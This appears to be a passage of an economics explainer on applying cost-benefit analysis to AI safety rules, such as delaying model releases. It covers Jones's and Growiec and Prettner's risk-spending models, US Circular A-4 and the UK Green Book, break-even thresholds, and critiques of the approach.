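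But if Jones's growth rates are right, $9.2 billion greatly understates the cost of a delay. Losing three months of the extra growth would leave consumption about 2% lower than otherwise, a loss of around $380 billion in the first year alone. To offset that first-year loss, the delay would have to cut the probability of the 10-million-death disaster by 27 in 10,000. No survey about today's tools could detect the loss from slower growth. The 10% growth rate is an assumption, though, chosen to be favorable to AI, and Jones describes his yearly extinction risks as "completely made up".

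Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's development as given and asks what people should pay to make it safer. The benefit is now the value of the lives saved. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's main case has three assumptions:

- AI will cause human extinction with a probability of 1% over the next decade if nobody spends anything to prevent it.
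- Spending could remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

In this case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small, the spending did little to reduce it, or both.

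A rule that permanently kept new models three months behind would cost consumers about 0.05% of GDP a year, but that small cost doesn't show that the rule is worthwhile. Whether it breaks even depends on how well it works, which is unknown. Jones had to make an assumption about the same unknown for safety spending, so his results show that large sums would be justified if people knew how to use them to improve safety.

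*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which AI could raise growth to 30% a year. Even if the probability of catastrophe is about 1%, near the bottom of the range of expert estimates, the model's hypothetical planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk entirely. That is more than ten times the $172 billion consumer surplus. But no rule Congress is considering would eliminate the risk.

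### What official guidance allows

US agencies are again using the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2023 revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but the budget office withdrew it on February 12, 2025. A White House list of the office's memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026.

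The 2003 circular favors evidence from behavior but does not let agencies ignore surveys. If the two kinds of evidence give very different values, agencies should compare the size and quality of each, according to the passage that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) quotes. The circular also calls for surveys to remind people of their budgets and of substitutes, and to include scope tests. The AI surveys do neither, so an agency that relied on them would depart from the circular.

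The circular is more helpful on uncertainty. When an agency can't put a value on an important effect, the 2003 text recommends a threshold or break-even analysis like the one above. For rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more, it calls for a formal analysis of the uncertainties, so a three-month delay would need one even at the lowest of the three cost estimates. The White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a short official guide to the circular, treats uncertainty and effects without a dollar value as separate steps of the analysis.

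The 2023 revision of the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* has been withdrawn, but one piece of its advice is still useful. It told agencies to analyze at least three versions of each important provision: the proposed one, a stricter one and a cheaper one other than doing nothing. It also encouraged them to report what each stricter version adds to the one before.

This could change the verdict on a delay. Suppose a one-month review would cut the probability of the 10-million-death disaster by 9 in 100,000, and a three-month review would cut it by 10 in 100,000. The three-month review would cost $9.2 billion, so it passes the break-even test, which requires a cut of only 6.5 in 100,000. But the last two months account for about $6.1 billion of that cost and would have to cut the probability by another 4.3 in 100,000 to break even. They would cut it by only 1 in 100,000, so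 the agency should choose the one-month review.

British guidance is more open to surveys. The Green Book allows stated preference evidence when there is no suitable market price. The UK government's *Economic Valuation with Stated Preference Techniques* (2002) notes that health and safety policy has long used surveys of what people would pay to reduce their risk of illness, injury or death. So a British regulator might find survey evidence on both the costs and the benefits of a safety rule. The Green Book calls the break-even point, where a different option becomes the better one, the "switching value".

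### Ranges, thresholds and their critics

A single figure for the cost of a rule leaves out most of what determines the verdict. An agency could instead report that a three-month delay would cost consumers between $4 billion and $43 billion, with $9.2 billion as the best estimate, and show how much the rule would have to reduce risk to justify the delay at each figure. Economists would then estimate the cost and safety researchers would judge whether the reduction is plausible, so neither group would have to invent a figure outside its own field.

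This approach is weak for very large disasters, because the thresholds are so low that almost any rule seems to pass. If the disaster would kill every American, the delay needs to cut its probability by only 2 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a supporter of a useless rule can always claim that the rule achieves it. It helps to ask supporters to explain step by step how the rule would prevent the disaster, and to compare it with cheaper rules that they could defend with the same argument.

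Some critics think cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool altogether for decisions about AI safety rules. They point out that nobody has good evidence for the probabilities, and that people who never use chatbots would bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses ignores this second problem unless someone pays those people for the risk they bear.

These critics can point to one of Jones's results. If the future is given more weight and AI is assumed to halve the death rate and bring unlimited consumption, a risk of extinction of about 90% is acceptable in his first model, because the long lives of the many people who might be born outweigh the near-certain deaths of everyone now alive. Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain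 death of 10% of the population, but the two are equal in his model.

The British guide also says that cost-benefit analysis is limited when analysts can't put a money value on some important effects. It suggests alternatives such as multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score each option on several criteria and weight the scores. This lets them consider consent and fairness alongside lives and convenience. But choosing the weights, such as 60% for safety and 10% for convenience, still means deciding how much convenience a given amount of safety is worth.

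A regulator could also refuse to trade lives against convenience and forbid the release of any model whose risk of causing a disaster is above a fixed limit, but someone would still have to choose the limit. If lowering it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million meant testing for a year instead of three months, consumers would lose another $28 billion on the middle estimate. The extra safety would be worth about $1.3 billion if the disaster would kill 10 million Americans, and about $43 billion if it would kill every American.
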